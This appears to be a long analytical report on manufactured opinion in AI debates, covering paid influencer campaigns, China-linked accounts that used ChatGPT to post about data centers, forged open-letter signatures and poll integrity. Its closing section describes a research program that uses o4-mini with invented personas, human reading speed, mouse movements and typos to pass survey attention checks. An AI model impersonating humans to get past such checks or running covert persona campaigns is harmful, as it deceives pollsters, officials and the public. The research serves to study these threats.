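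But the charge is a weak explanation of why Americans dislike AI. Much of that dislike concerns jobs and privacy, which were never the main interest of the donors Sacks names. Donors also cannot buy answers in a random poll. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI jumped soon after ChatGPT came out and then levelled off. If philanthropic money had been driving it, concern would more likely have kept rising, although industry advertising may have held it down.

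The charge is more plausible for fear of extinction, an idea that few people would come up with on their own. Organisations with philanthropic funding did a lot to spread it, but spreading an argument is different from faking public support for it. The funding doesn't change whether the argument is sound, and people inside the companies make it too. Johnston reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed the idea of pacing AI development in July, two months before Coxon resigned. Their financial interests are unclear, because slower development could cost them money, while talk of godlike machines might make their employers look more valuable.

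### Four questions for both sides

The two sides accuse each other of the same thing, so the same questions should apply to both: whether the speakers are real, whether someone pays them to say this, whether they disclose the payment, and whether they would say the same thing unpaid.

| Speakers | Real? | Paid? | Disclosed? | Would they say it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acutus's "Michael Chen" | No | Software; probably a vendor's tool | No | Nobody there to hold a view |
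| Build American AI's influencers | Yes | Yes | The ad, but not the sponsor | Doubtful, given the script |
| Its 500,000 supporters | Apparently | No, but ads recruited them | The group, but not the ad spending | Some would not |
| "John Doomer" | No | Unknown | No | No, if an opponent ran it |
| Urban Legend's influencers | Yes | Very likely | Almost never | Many probably would |
| Industry investors and staff in September | Yes | By their employers | Usually obvious | Mostly yes |
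| Safety groups with grants | Yes | Yes | Varies | Mostly yes |
| Jacob Coxon | Yes | No sign of it | Disputed, over publicity help | Yes |

By this test, the clearest fabrications came from the side that plays risk down. The safety movement's main problem is that much of its money comes from a few donors, which people can at least partly discover. But the Midas Project investigates AI companies, and nobody seems to have traced links on the safety side as skillfully. The three cautious articles in the Urban Legend campaigns suggest that such an investigation would find something.

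The investigators should also disclose who writes and funds their work. A reader who commented on the Acutus investigation complained that Model Republic's About page didn't say who wrote or funded it. The complaint was reasonable, even though Johnston had signed the article.

Outsiders can often answer the first three questions with public records, a site's code or a tracking link. The fourth is harder because it asks what someone would have done without the payment. The best evidence is what that person said before being paid. An influencer who had praised Trump's trade policy for years probably needed little persuasion to share an article about it, while one who had posted only about children's sports and suddenly began posting about the AI race with China probably needed more. The answer doesn't excuse hiding the payment, but it helps readers judge how much the opinion is worth as evidence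 of what people think.

### What happened to opinion

Public attention to AI rose in September. Polling by Blue Rose Research, which Johnston cites, suggests that the importance people attach to AI grew more in one week than in the previous year. This doesn't necessarily mean that people became more worried, since they can also care more about a subject because they are tired of being told to fear it.

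The polls provide little evidence about the effect of the backlash. The Quinnipiac University Poll at the end of September came after three weeks of both warnings and attacks on the people giving them. It found widespread concern about human survival but gives no earlier figure for comparison. Opinion on whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life had hardly changed since March. Either the warnings and the backlash cancelled out, or neither had much effect on that question.

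Johnston describes the weeks after Coxon's post as a preference cascade in support of AI safety, and says that the backlash is "working". The cascade claim has some support, since people such as Hubinger spoke up within hours, but many others may have changed their minds or heard of the subject for the first time. He points mostly to politicians, including the president, as evidence that the backlash is working. Trump may already have agreed with the critics, and no poll shows that their posts made ordinary people less worried or made worried people think they were in a minority.

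Leading the Future caused friction inside OpenAI. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, OpenAI employees pressed the company at a tense meeting in May to explain its links to the super PAC. OpenAI published its denial on June 1. One of the super PAC's operatives then described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say", which the company disputes.

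Exposure also left it unclear what OpenAI wants. Obsolete quotes Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, as saying that congressional offices routinely treat the super PAC's positions as OpenAI's. If he is right, either some legislators are mistaken about the company's views or OpenAI's denials are misleading.

The Tech Oversight Project argues that the industry's money has become a liability for candidates who accept it, but its evidence doesn't justify its confidence. It cites its own poll of two congressional districts, in one of which more than half of voters saw a red flag in policies backed by "the Big Tech billionaires in bed with Donald Trump". If the question used that wording, the result mostly reflects how voters reacted to the wording.

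Fake and paid posts may discredit real people who are relaxed about AI. About a third of Americans, roughly 90 million adults, expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. Anyone who has read about Michael Chen and the scripted mothers now has a reason to assume that a cheerful post about AI is an advertisement, though most such posts are not.

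## China-linked accounts in the data center debate

Most of the hidden campaigns that reporters exposed inside the United States in 2026 served the AI industry, but the best-documented foreign campaign worked against it. Accounts linked to China posed as Americans and complained that AI data centers were driving up electricity bills. Almost nobody saw their posts, but far more people later heard about the accounts from politicians and investors, who took them as a sign that opposition to data centers was foreign.

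### The "Data Center Bandwagon"

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned, both probably operated from the People's Republic of China (PRC). OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon" and thinks its operators worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. ChatGPT isn't available in China, so they used VPNs to reach it. They wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese and asked for English output for their American audience. The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", mainly attacked American trade policy.

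The campaign's operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips and short comments about a regional newspaper's report on a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available. They wanted the comments to blame data centers for higher prices and to say that ordinary households would end up paying. Fake accounts then posted the results on X with links to genuine news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction and, despite the campaign's hostility to data centers, #datacentersuccess. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) dates this work to late 2025 and early 2026.

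The operators also used ChatGPT to write code that automated logins, tidy lists of usernames and polish internal reports. One report, about Facebook, recommended creating believable everyday characters, having accounts interact so that the interest looked spontaneous, and keeping backup accounts. As written, this plan resembles the AI swarms that worry researchers. The team also worked on topics other than data centers. It invented Chinese immigrants who urged a former Chinese police officer on YouTube to criticise America, and it asked for insults against a Chinese dissident, which ChatGPT refused to write.

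The operators faked the identities of the people complaining about electricity prices, but prices had risen. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* cites a Goldman Sachs figure that electricity prices rose 6.9% in the year to February 2026, and TechSpot cites a Bloomberg finding of increases of up to 267% in areas near data centers. Developers dispute how much of the rise they caused.

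### How OpenAI rated its reach

OpenAI published no count of the accounts or posts. It rated the campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now the company's principal investigator and the report's author, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale has six categories:

| Category | How far the message travels |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, and no further than the community where it started |
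| 2 | Several platforms without spreading on any of them, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream news media pick it up |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It provokes a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

CyberScoop reports ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns. OpenAI's report gives "Tech and Tariffs" the 1, so the data center campaign must have the 2. The higher rating is presumably for posting on several platforms, since OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". The scale measures how far a message spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind.

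OpenAI needs data centers and gains if the public thinks China is stirring up opposition to them. That makes it easier to believe what Nimmo told reporters, that the debate already existed and that he saw no sign of the operation succeeding. But the company decides which operations to look for and report, and outsiders can't examine the ChatGPT accounts.

### Two hundred accounts out of 200,000

On August 27, X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate", according to X's statement, reproduced in the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*. X didn't say how many people saw the posts or what the other accounts were doing.

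Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, checked X's claim by searching an archive of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's screenshots (The Next Web, *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*). He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X had apparently suspended the accounts within days, so its August statement announced a removal from months earlier. Some of the cartoons had already appeared in OpenAI's report, which means the two disclosures largely describe the same operation, and adding them together would count much of it twice.

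Linvill's search covered one hashtag on one platform. He says each account posted two or three times, but 90 posts from 59 accounts average only about 1.5 each, so he probably missed some posts. Nobody has published figures for Facebook, where the operators had the most elaborate plans.

Such operations usually fail. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta, who analysed them for years at the Stanford Internet Observatory, recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 midterm elections. They posted 705,864 tweets, and 84% of these got no likes, though one got more than 31,000 engagements. She criticizes X for releasing no data on the new case, whereas Twitter used to let outside researchers study the accounts it removed.

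### The real opposition

In the Annenberg survey last summer, three-fifths of American adults opposed new data centers in their area. That share represents about 160 million people, or around 800,000 for each of the 200 China-linked accounts on X.

The timing also rules out a large role for the fake accounts. The news outlet Heatmap has asked registered voters the same question about data centers near their homes four times. According to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), 42% were opposed in August 2025, 51% in February 2026 and about 75% in August 2026. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, puts the May figure at 71%. Opposition rose by 9 points in the half-year that included the January posts, and by 20 points in the next three months, after X had apparently suspended the accounts.

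Other polls find less local opposition, but usually still a majority. Jones (2026), *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that 48% of Americans in Gallup's survey were strongly opposed. The latest figure is 57%, from Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* on November 23. One poll, a Harvard/MIT survey cited in Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, found more support (40%) than opposition (32%).

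Officials have acted on the opposition. New York paused new data centers for a year, and Texas governor Greg Abbott says his state's new rules have stopped about 1,800 projects. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, counts more than $130 billion of projects that opponents defeated or developers cancelled in the first half of 2026 in *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026). The group has an interest in a high count, but a House committee that suspects foreign influence cited an estimate of $45.8 billion in delayed or blocked projects in Virginia alone. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90% of public comments at hundreds of local government meetings were negative. People who attend such meetings aren't a random sample, but their attendance is hard to fake.

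The industry's one fair point is that fake accounts could in principle reach most opponents of data centers. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) describes a poll in which only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home, so most must have formed their views from news, friends or social media.

If any fabricated accounts did reach them, they were more likely Facebook pages run for profit than the Chinese operation. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes "Indiana Life", a page based in Bangladesh that repeatedly warns of harm to Indiana, and a similar page called "Kansas Life". "Indiana Life" has 44,000 followers, though nobody knows how many of them live in Indiana. Such pages pose as neighbours, but the research company Graphika told WIRED that they may exist only to make money. WIRED's article, *China Didn’t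 Make People Hate Data Centers*, adds that Graphika found domestic voices leading the online debate.

### Who blamed China

The theory that China was behind the backlash came before most of the evidence. In May, the investor Kevin O'Leary, who was promoting a huge data center in Utah, said he had "irrefutable" proof that protest organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that he called two local groups "cells". One of them had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, though O'Leary's account credited it with millions of dollars in Chinese money. O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026).

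Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May that opposition to data centers was "not organic and local". On June 4, six days before OpenAI published its report, House Republicans asked the FBI for a briefing on foreign campaigns (Portuondo, 2026, *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*). Senator Tom Cotton's letter to the Justice Department is dated the same day as OpenAI's report but cites the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank (Cotton, 2026). Cotton acknowledged that Americans had valid concerns about costs.

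Six House members cited OpenAI's findings in the first footnote of a July letter from Rep. Gooden's office (2026), which asked the Justice Department to investigate. Bloomberg ran the headline *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026), although OpenAI had looked for such an effect and not found one. After X's announcement, Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, wrote that China's psychological operations had "been working", and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, agreed. Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote that the negative sentiment "started with China". Berrien's *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* describes the number of accounts, 200,000, as staggering, although 99.9% of them had no known connection with data centers.

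People in both parties objected, as did people who favour building. Abbott said none of his decisions had "anything to do with China" and that he had listened to constituents. Masley, who thinks the backlash often overstates the harm, still found the evidence for a Chinese role weak. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said every report he had seen on Chinese data center propaganda came from a technology company with a "vested interest". Even Sam Lyman, who wrote the Bitcoin Policy Institute's reports, described an "otherwise organic opposition movement" that Beijing was trying to magnify.

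Lyman's main charge is about funding rather than bots. Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, funds left-wing American groups, some of which now campaign against data centers. Masley accepts that groups in this network helped block projects in one or two places. Their members are real people who may have an undisclosed sponsor, so they deserve the same questions as the industry's paid influencers. The reports that Republicans cited do not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns.

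In his letter, Cotton also extended the charge from power bills to AI risk. He objected to a panel Senator Bernie Sanders held on "the existential threat of AI" because two of its four members had links to the Chinese government.

### The liar's dividend

Talk of Chinese bots makes it easier to dismiss real opponents of data centers as fake. This is an example of the "liar's dividend," a term the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined for the advantage politicians could gain by passing off genuine recordings as deepfakes.

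Suppose 100 real people comment on a proposed data center and 60 of them oppose it. A reader who has heard about Chinese bots dismisses half of the opponents as fake, counts 30 opponents among 70 people (43%), and mistakes a majority for a minority. A forger would have to add 40 fake supporters to get the same result, since 60 out of 140 is also 43%. In this example, the rumour about bots misleads the reader as much as 40 fake accounts would, and no platform can remove the rumour.

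Rumours also travel further. X's statement about the 200 accounts had 3.2 million views, while the posts that Linvill found had no audience.

There is evidence from politics that such dismissals work. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 Americans, on how politicians' responses to true scandal stories affect their support. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. By analogy, an online comment should be easier to dismiss than a crowd filmed at a council meeting, but nobody has tested this for opinions about AI.

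So far there is no sign that talk of China has reduced opposition to data centers. In a YouGov poll released two days before X's announcement, 47% of Americans said new data centers were bad for the country and 24% said they were good. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026), conducted in the days just after the announcement, found 51% saying bad and 20% saying good. The change is small enough to be chance. Neither poll measured whether people had become warier of speaking or what they thought others believed, which is where the dividend would show first. One of the groups O'Leary accused laughed at the accusation and made a fundraising video about it, but a resident without an organisation might prefer to keep quiet.

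### Who looks like a bot

In *Disagree? You Must Be a Bot!*, Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021) had 151 people judge whether 24 Twitter profiles belonged to humans or bots. Participants who knew Twitter well rated profiles they disagreed with as more bot-like than profiles they agreed with, even when the profile was plainly human. This seemed to happen because people found profiles that shared their views more credible, and so more human.

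*Asymmetrical Perceptions of Partisan Political Bots* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that, among 656 Americans, Republicans more often mistook conservative bots for people, while Democrats more often mistook conservative people for bots. Both errors make one's own side look larger than it is. Both studies are small and predate accounts written by good language models, which presumably give readers fewer real clues and leave more room for prejudice.

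If the pattern holds, news of a Chinese bot farm will mainly change how supporters of data centers see their opponents, since opponents already have reasons to think the anger is real. Stories about the AI industry's hidden accounts should likewise change how people who worry about AI see its supporters. DiResta compares this to Americans on the left dismissing opponents as "Russian bots" after 2016.

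### The Russian accounts of 2016

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran that earlier campaign using accounts whose staff posed as Americans. The campaign was far larger than the data center posts, and researchers have measured its effects better than those of any other influence campaign. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users during the 2016 election campaign and matched their answers to the posts that would have appeared in their feeds.

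About 15 people, or 1% of the sample, accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. The most exposed tended to be strong Republicans, who were the least likely to need persuading. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on issues, their polarisation or their vote.

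A sample of 1,500 can't detect small effects. Its margin of error on a simple percentage is about 2.5 points, and Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each. The study also measured exposure only on Twitter, not on Facebook or Instagram. Someone who read a Russian account's tweet in a newspaper that had mistaken it for an ordinary American's would have counted as unexposed.

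The study by Eady and colleagues also did not measure perceived opinion or willingness to speak. A Republican who saw hundreds of fake Republicans might have kept the same views but become surer that the neighbours shared them. Eady and colleagues warn that the campaign could have damaged trust in the election even if its posts changed no votes, because Americans spent years arguing about whether Russia had decided the result. That effect would have reached people who never saw a Russian post, so comparing exposed with unexposed users would not detect it.

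## Open letters and false signatures

The fake accounts in the data center debate posed as ordinary Americans. On a technical question such as whether AI could cause a catastrophe, many people would rather know what experts think, and open letters are the most visible sign of expert opinion. One false signature on a letter can matter more than hundreds of fake accounts, because readers give a famous researcher's name more weight than a stranger's comment.

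### The pause letter of March 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. According to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, the early list of signatories included false entries for Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Gorrell, writing for Pirate Wires, also names Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule as false entries.

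Xi's entry misspelled "People's Republic" and probably fooled nobody. Altman's was more plausible and more damaging, because he appeared to be asking his own company to stop work on its next model. An officer of the institute told Gorrell that it had removed the fake Altman and Gates signatures and tightened its checks, but Altman's name then appeared on the list again.

The Future of Life Institute blamed a leak for the false signatures on its open letter. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote that people had shared the letter on social media before the planned release, and that someone had "incorrectly and maliciously added" names. The leak explains their timing, but the main weakness was the sign-up form. In *FLI open letter*, commenters on the forum LessWrong noticed that names appeared on the list at once and that staff seemed to delete the fakes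 afterwards. One commenter had helped run an earlier petition where two organisers read every name before publishing it, which delayed signatures by an hour or two.

The Future of Life Institute then stopped displaying new names, at a little over 1,100, so that its checks could catch up. It told Vice that it had verified all signatories through direct communication, but in its FAQ it vouched only for the names at the top of the list. The institute now has stricter rules for open letters. It puts every published signature through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. It labels a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or the person has publicly said they signed.

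Nobody seems to have established who added the false names. It could have been a supporter trying to make the list more impressive, an opponent trying to discredit it, or a prankster. Whatever the motive, the letter's critics benefited. Vice put the false signatures in its headline, PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* repeated the story, and Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, warned TIME's readers that the magazine couldn't verify every signature. Several people who work in AI told Gorrell that they "didn't trust any of it". The five known fakes were less than half a percent of more than 1,100 names, but reporters had to contact Musk and others to confirm that their signatures were real. This is another example of the liar's dividend, though here the fakes that created it nominally supported the letter's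 warning.

Genuine names can also mislead readers about how much support a letter has. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that four experts objected after the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause cited their work. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that a citation meant only that the expert endorsed that one sentence. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, signed the letter but then wrote that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. The institute accepted this and said that signatories needn't agree with everything. Counting all 1,100 signatures as support for the pause would therefore have overstated that support, even with every fake removed.

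### Three later statements

The organisers of later statements checked names more carefully and, in two of the three cases, asked for less.

| Statement | What signatories endorsed | How organisers checked names |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems beyond GPT-4 | At first, mostly by deleting fakes once they appeared |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Email confirmation or personal contact |
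| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Email check, filters and staff review; some names came from a partner's petition |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI | Organisers' checks; about a quarter of the names hidden from the public |

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement is a single sentence of 22 words. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter, including Altman, signed this one. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but no leaders from Meta did. The organisers checked names before publishing them and listed only people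 they considered notable enough, so the list was not meant to show how many people agreed with the statement.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to change what people thought others believed. It explains that worried people found it hard to voice their concerns, and that the statement should create "common knowledge" that many experts shared them. Common knowledge is something everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. In terms of the threshold models, the organisers wanted to show people with high thresholds, who speak only after many others have, that others had already spoken. A genuine list of signatures can do this honestly, but a forged one would work in the same way.

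Even a one-sentence statement can mean different things to the people who sign it. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed one, saw headlines about experts warning of extinction, and then wrote that he doesn't think AI poses a risk of human extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explains that he had read the sentence as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, serious but no cause for panic. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) suspected that most of the statement's signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off. Neither they nor the headline writers who assumed the opposite gave a count.

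The 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task, asked for much more. It also attracted a much wider range of signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* gives 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while another page on the institute's website gives 134,015, presumably from a later date. plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, thought the Ekō signatures were checked less. Even if every Ekō name were false, the smaller total would fall by only 7%.

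The way the institute presented its results was a bigger problem than the Ekō names. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Tegmark as saying at the launch that 95% of Americans are against racing to superintelligence and that experts "want to ban it". The first figure comes from a poll in which 5% supported unregulated development as it stands, so Tegmark was counting everyone else, including anyone who was unsure. In that poll, 64% wanted no superintelligence until it was proven safe. The list of signatories proves that some eminent experts want a ban, but it can't show what experts in general want because it includes only people who agreed to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* overgeneralized in a similar way when it credited the coalition with creating a "powerful consensus opinion".

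Few people inside the leading companies signed in 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) counted two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine months later, hundreds of employees at these companies endorsed Pacing the Frontier, which the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode supported. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has a copy of the list saved on July 28, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. It includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) reported 1,273 verified signatories. Jacob Coxon's name was on the list in July, six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic.

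This jump is weak evidence that insiders had changed their minds about AI or lost their fear of speaking, because the two requests were very different. Allwork.Space's *More than 1,100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026) quotes the July signatories as asking for "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", which someone could support without wanting to slow AI now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called this a request for an "AI slowdown plan", which is fair if readers notice the word "plan". According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI itself said that the world may at some point need to pace AI. Milder statements attract more signatures, but each signature reveals less about the signer's views.

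### The Oregon Petition and the missing denominator

The best-known misleading list of experts is about climate change. In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, began mailing American scientists a petition card. Signatories agreed that there was no convincing scientific evidence that greenhouse gases were causing, or would cause in the foreseeable future, "catastrophic heating" of the atmosphere. The mailing included a letter from Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and an article formatted like a paper in the academy's journal. The academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition. Pranksters added Geri Halliwell of the Spice Girls to the list as a scientist.

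The petition gathered more than 31,000 names, and opponents of climate policy cited it for years as proof that scientists were divided. Most of the names were probably real, but anyone with a degree in a scientific or related field could sign, including doctors and engineers. Only 39 signatories listed climatology as their field. American universities have awarded more than ten million degrees in the eligible fields since 1970, so the signatories were about 0.3% of those eligible.

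A signature count is a numerator without a denominator. The number of people who sign depends on four things:

signatures = size of the profession × share who hear of the letter × share of those who agree × share of those who then sign.

Suppose a profession has 100,000 members, a letter gets 1,000 signatures, and one in five of those who hear of it and agree with it sign. If half the profession heard of the letter, 10% agree with it. If a tenth heard of it, 50% agree, and if only a twentieth did, everyone agrees. The headline would be the same in all three cases. A letter taking the opposite view might well get 1,000 signatures too.

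Critics can just as easily choose a misleading denominator. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter in favour of limits on military AI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported the number of signatures alongside the size of each workforce, nearly 200,000 at Google's parent company and fewer than 10,000 at OpenAI. By that measure, the 191 Google signatories in July were 0.1% of the staff and the 330 from OpenAI were at least 3.3%. But most people at Google do not work on its most advanced models. If 5,000 do, and all the signatories were among them, the share would be nearly 4%.

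A checked list of signatures establishes a minimum level of support. At least 533 people at Anthropic were willing to endorse the July statement, which refutes the claim that only outsiders want the option of slowing down. Estimating total support requires a survey of a random sample with a decent response rate. That is why the 2023 survey of AI researchers, despite its problems, is better evidence of what the field thinks than any of these letters.

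### Telling people what experts think

A study published in 2017 by Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested how the Oregon Petition affects beliefs about scientific consensus. More than 2,000 Americans estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, before and after seeing various messages. People who learned that 97% of climate scientists agree raised their estimates by about 20 percentage points. People who saw only a screenshot of the petition's website lowered theirs by 9 points. Those who saw both barely changed their estimates.

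Some participants saw both messages and a warning. A general warning that politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided preserved 6.5 points of the gain. A detailed warning, which explained that some signatures were fake and that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science, preserved 13 points. So telling people what share of signatories have relevant expertise does help them discount a list. However, the researchers measured these effects within minutes, and the detailed warning worked only because they knew in advance which petition people would see.

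Telling people that scientists agree changes their perception of the consensus much more than their own beliefs. In 2022, van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message about scientific consensus raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. This would move an average person to about the 71st percentile of the comparison group on perceived consensus, but only the 55th on belief. A 2024 experiment with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries found a similar gap, with effects of 0.47 on perceived consensus and 0.06 to 0.10 on beliefs. It found no direct effect on support for public action.

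Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with an AI letter, genuine or forged. The experiments on AI consensus messages described in the first section used messages favourable to the technology. The closest work on the extinction statement is by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which found in 2023 that 59% of American adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Asked why, 36% of those who disagreed mentioned other priorities, often climate change, and 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. A longer list of experts might sway some of the second group, but it would do little for people who accept the risk and care more about something else.

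An honest consensus message is also harder to write for AI than for climate change. The same 2023 survey of researchers supports "half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe" and "two-thirds of AI researchers expect good outcomes to be more likely than bad ones". Both statements are accurate, but either one alone would give readers a skewed impression, so someone could fake a consensus by quoting only one of them.

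### Are experts harder to fool?

Experts can spot false signatures more easily than the public because they know each other. LeCun learned quickly that his name was on the pause letter, and the institute deleted it. Some people in AI who spoke to Gorrell were "shocked" by names on the list because they had a fair idea of what the people named thought. A well-known researcher's colleagues would probably recognize a forged signature within a day, but people who saw only the first headline can believe it for much longer.

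Anonymous signatures remove this advantage. An engineer at Meta who sees "Anonymous — Meta" on the July list doesn't know which colleague to ask and has to trust the organisers. There is no sign that any of the 267 anonymous entries is false, but a forger could mislead insiders most easily with entries like these.

Small networks have drawbacks too. Researchers hear mostly from people at their own company and at the same few conferences, so they may mistake their circle's views for the field's. The language researchers surveyed in 2022 misjudged their colleagues' views on several questions. Scientists in general also seem to misjudge one another. In a survey of more than 3,000 American scientists published in 2007, Melissa Anderson and colleagues found that most respondents subscribed to norms such as sharing findings openly, but thought that other scientists' behaviour mostly went against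 them. Part of that gap may exist because respondents flattered themselves.

Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* reports that someone at a top AI company told him he would have signed the superintelligence statement if he had not feared the professional consequences. Tegmark invited employees to write to him saying they would sign if a certain number of colleagues, such as 5 or 10, also did. This applies Granovetter's idea of a threshold, and it protects people from exposure until enough of them have committed. It also relies on the organiser to report the count honestly. An organiser who falsely claimed to have nine pledges could persuade a tenth person to sign, and then recruit the missing nine.

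Pressure can also lead people to sign. Dario Amodei and several other co-founders of Anthropic signed the July statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An employee who disagreed with it might have found it easier to sign than to explain why they hadn't. Nearly half the signatories came from Anthropic, and readers can't tell from the list how many of them agreed with the statement and how many signed to please their leaders. They also can't tell whether the people who didn't sign were silently opposed, busy or on holiday.

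The evidence suggests that experts are harder to fool than other people about a named colleague's views, but perhaps no harder to fool about the views of their whole field. That evidence is limited to one survey of a single subfield, one survey of scientists' norms and a few anecdotes, and none of it comes from showing experts a fabricated majority. An experimenter could test this fairly cheaply at a conference by showing some researchers a made-up poll, asking all of them to guess their colleagues' views, and telling them the truth afterwards.

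## Opinion polls when respondents may be machines

A list of signatures can't show how many people disagree with it, but a good poll can. Reporters and legislators turn to polls when they suspect that a comment thread or a flood of emails misrepresents the public, so someone who corrupts a poll misleads even the people who tried to check. The polls most at risk are *opt-in* polls, which anyone can sign up to take online, usually for a small payment.

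### A machine that passes the checks

Survey companies have long had to remove people and simple programs that click at random to collect the payment. Their main tool is the attention check, a question that anyone who reads it carefully will get right. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested whether an AI respondent could pass these checks.

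The program has two parts. One reads the survey page, including any images and video, and enters the answers. The other, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, chooses the answers. For each survey, the program creates an imaginary person with an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and party, and keeps a record of that person's earlier answers. An imaginary 88-year-old with three children, for example, reported spending no time at children's sports events because the children had grown up. The program can also imitate human reading speed and mouse movements, and type answers one key at a time with typos and corrections.

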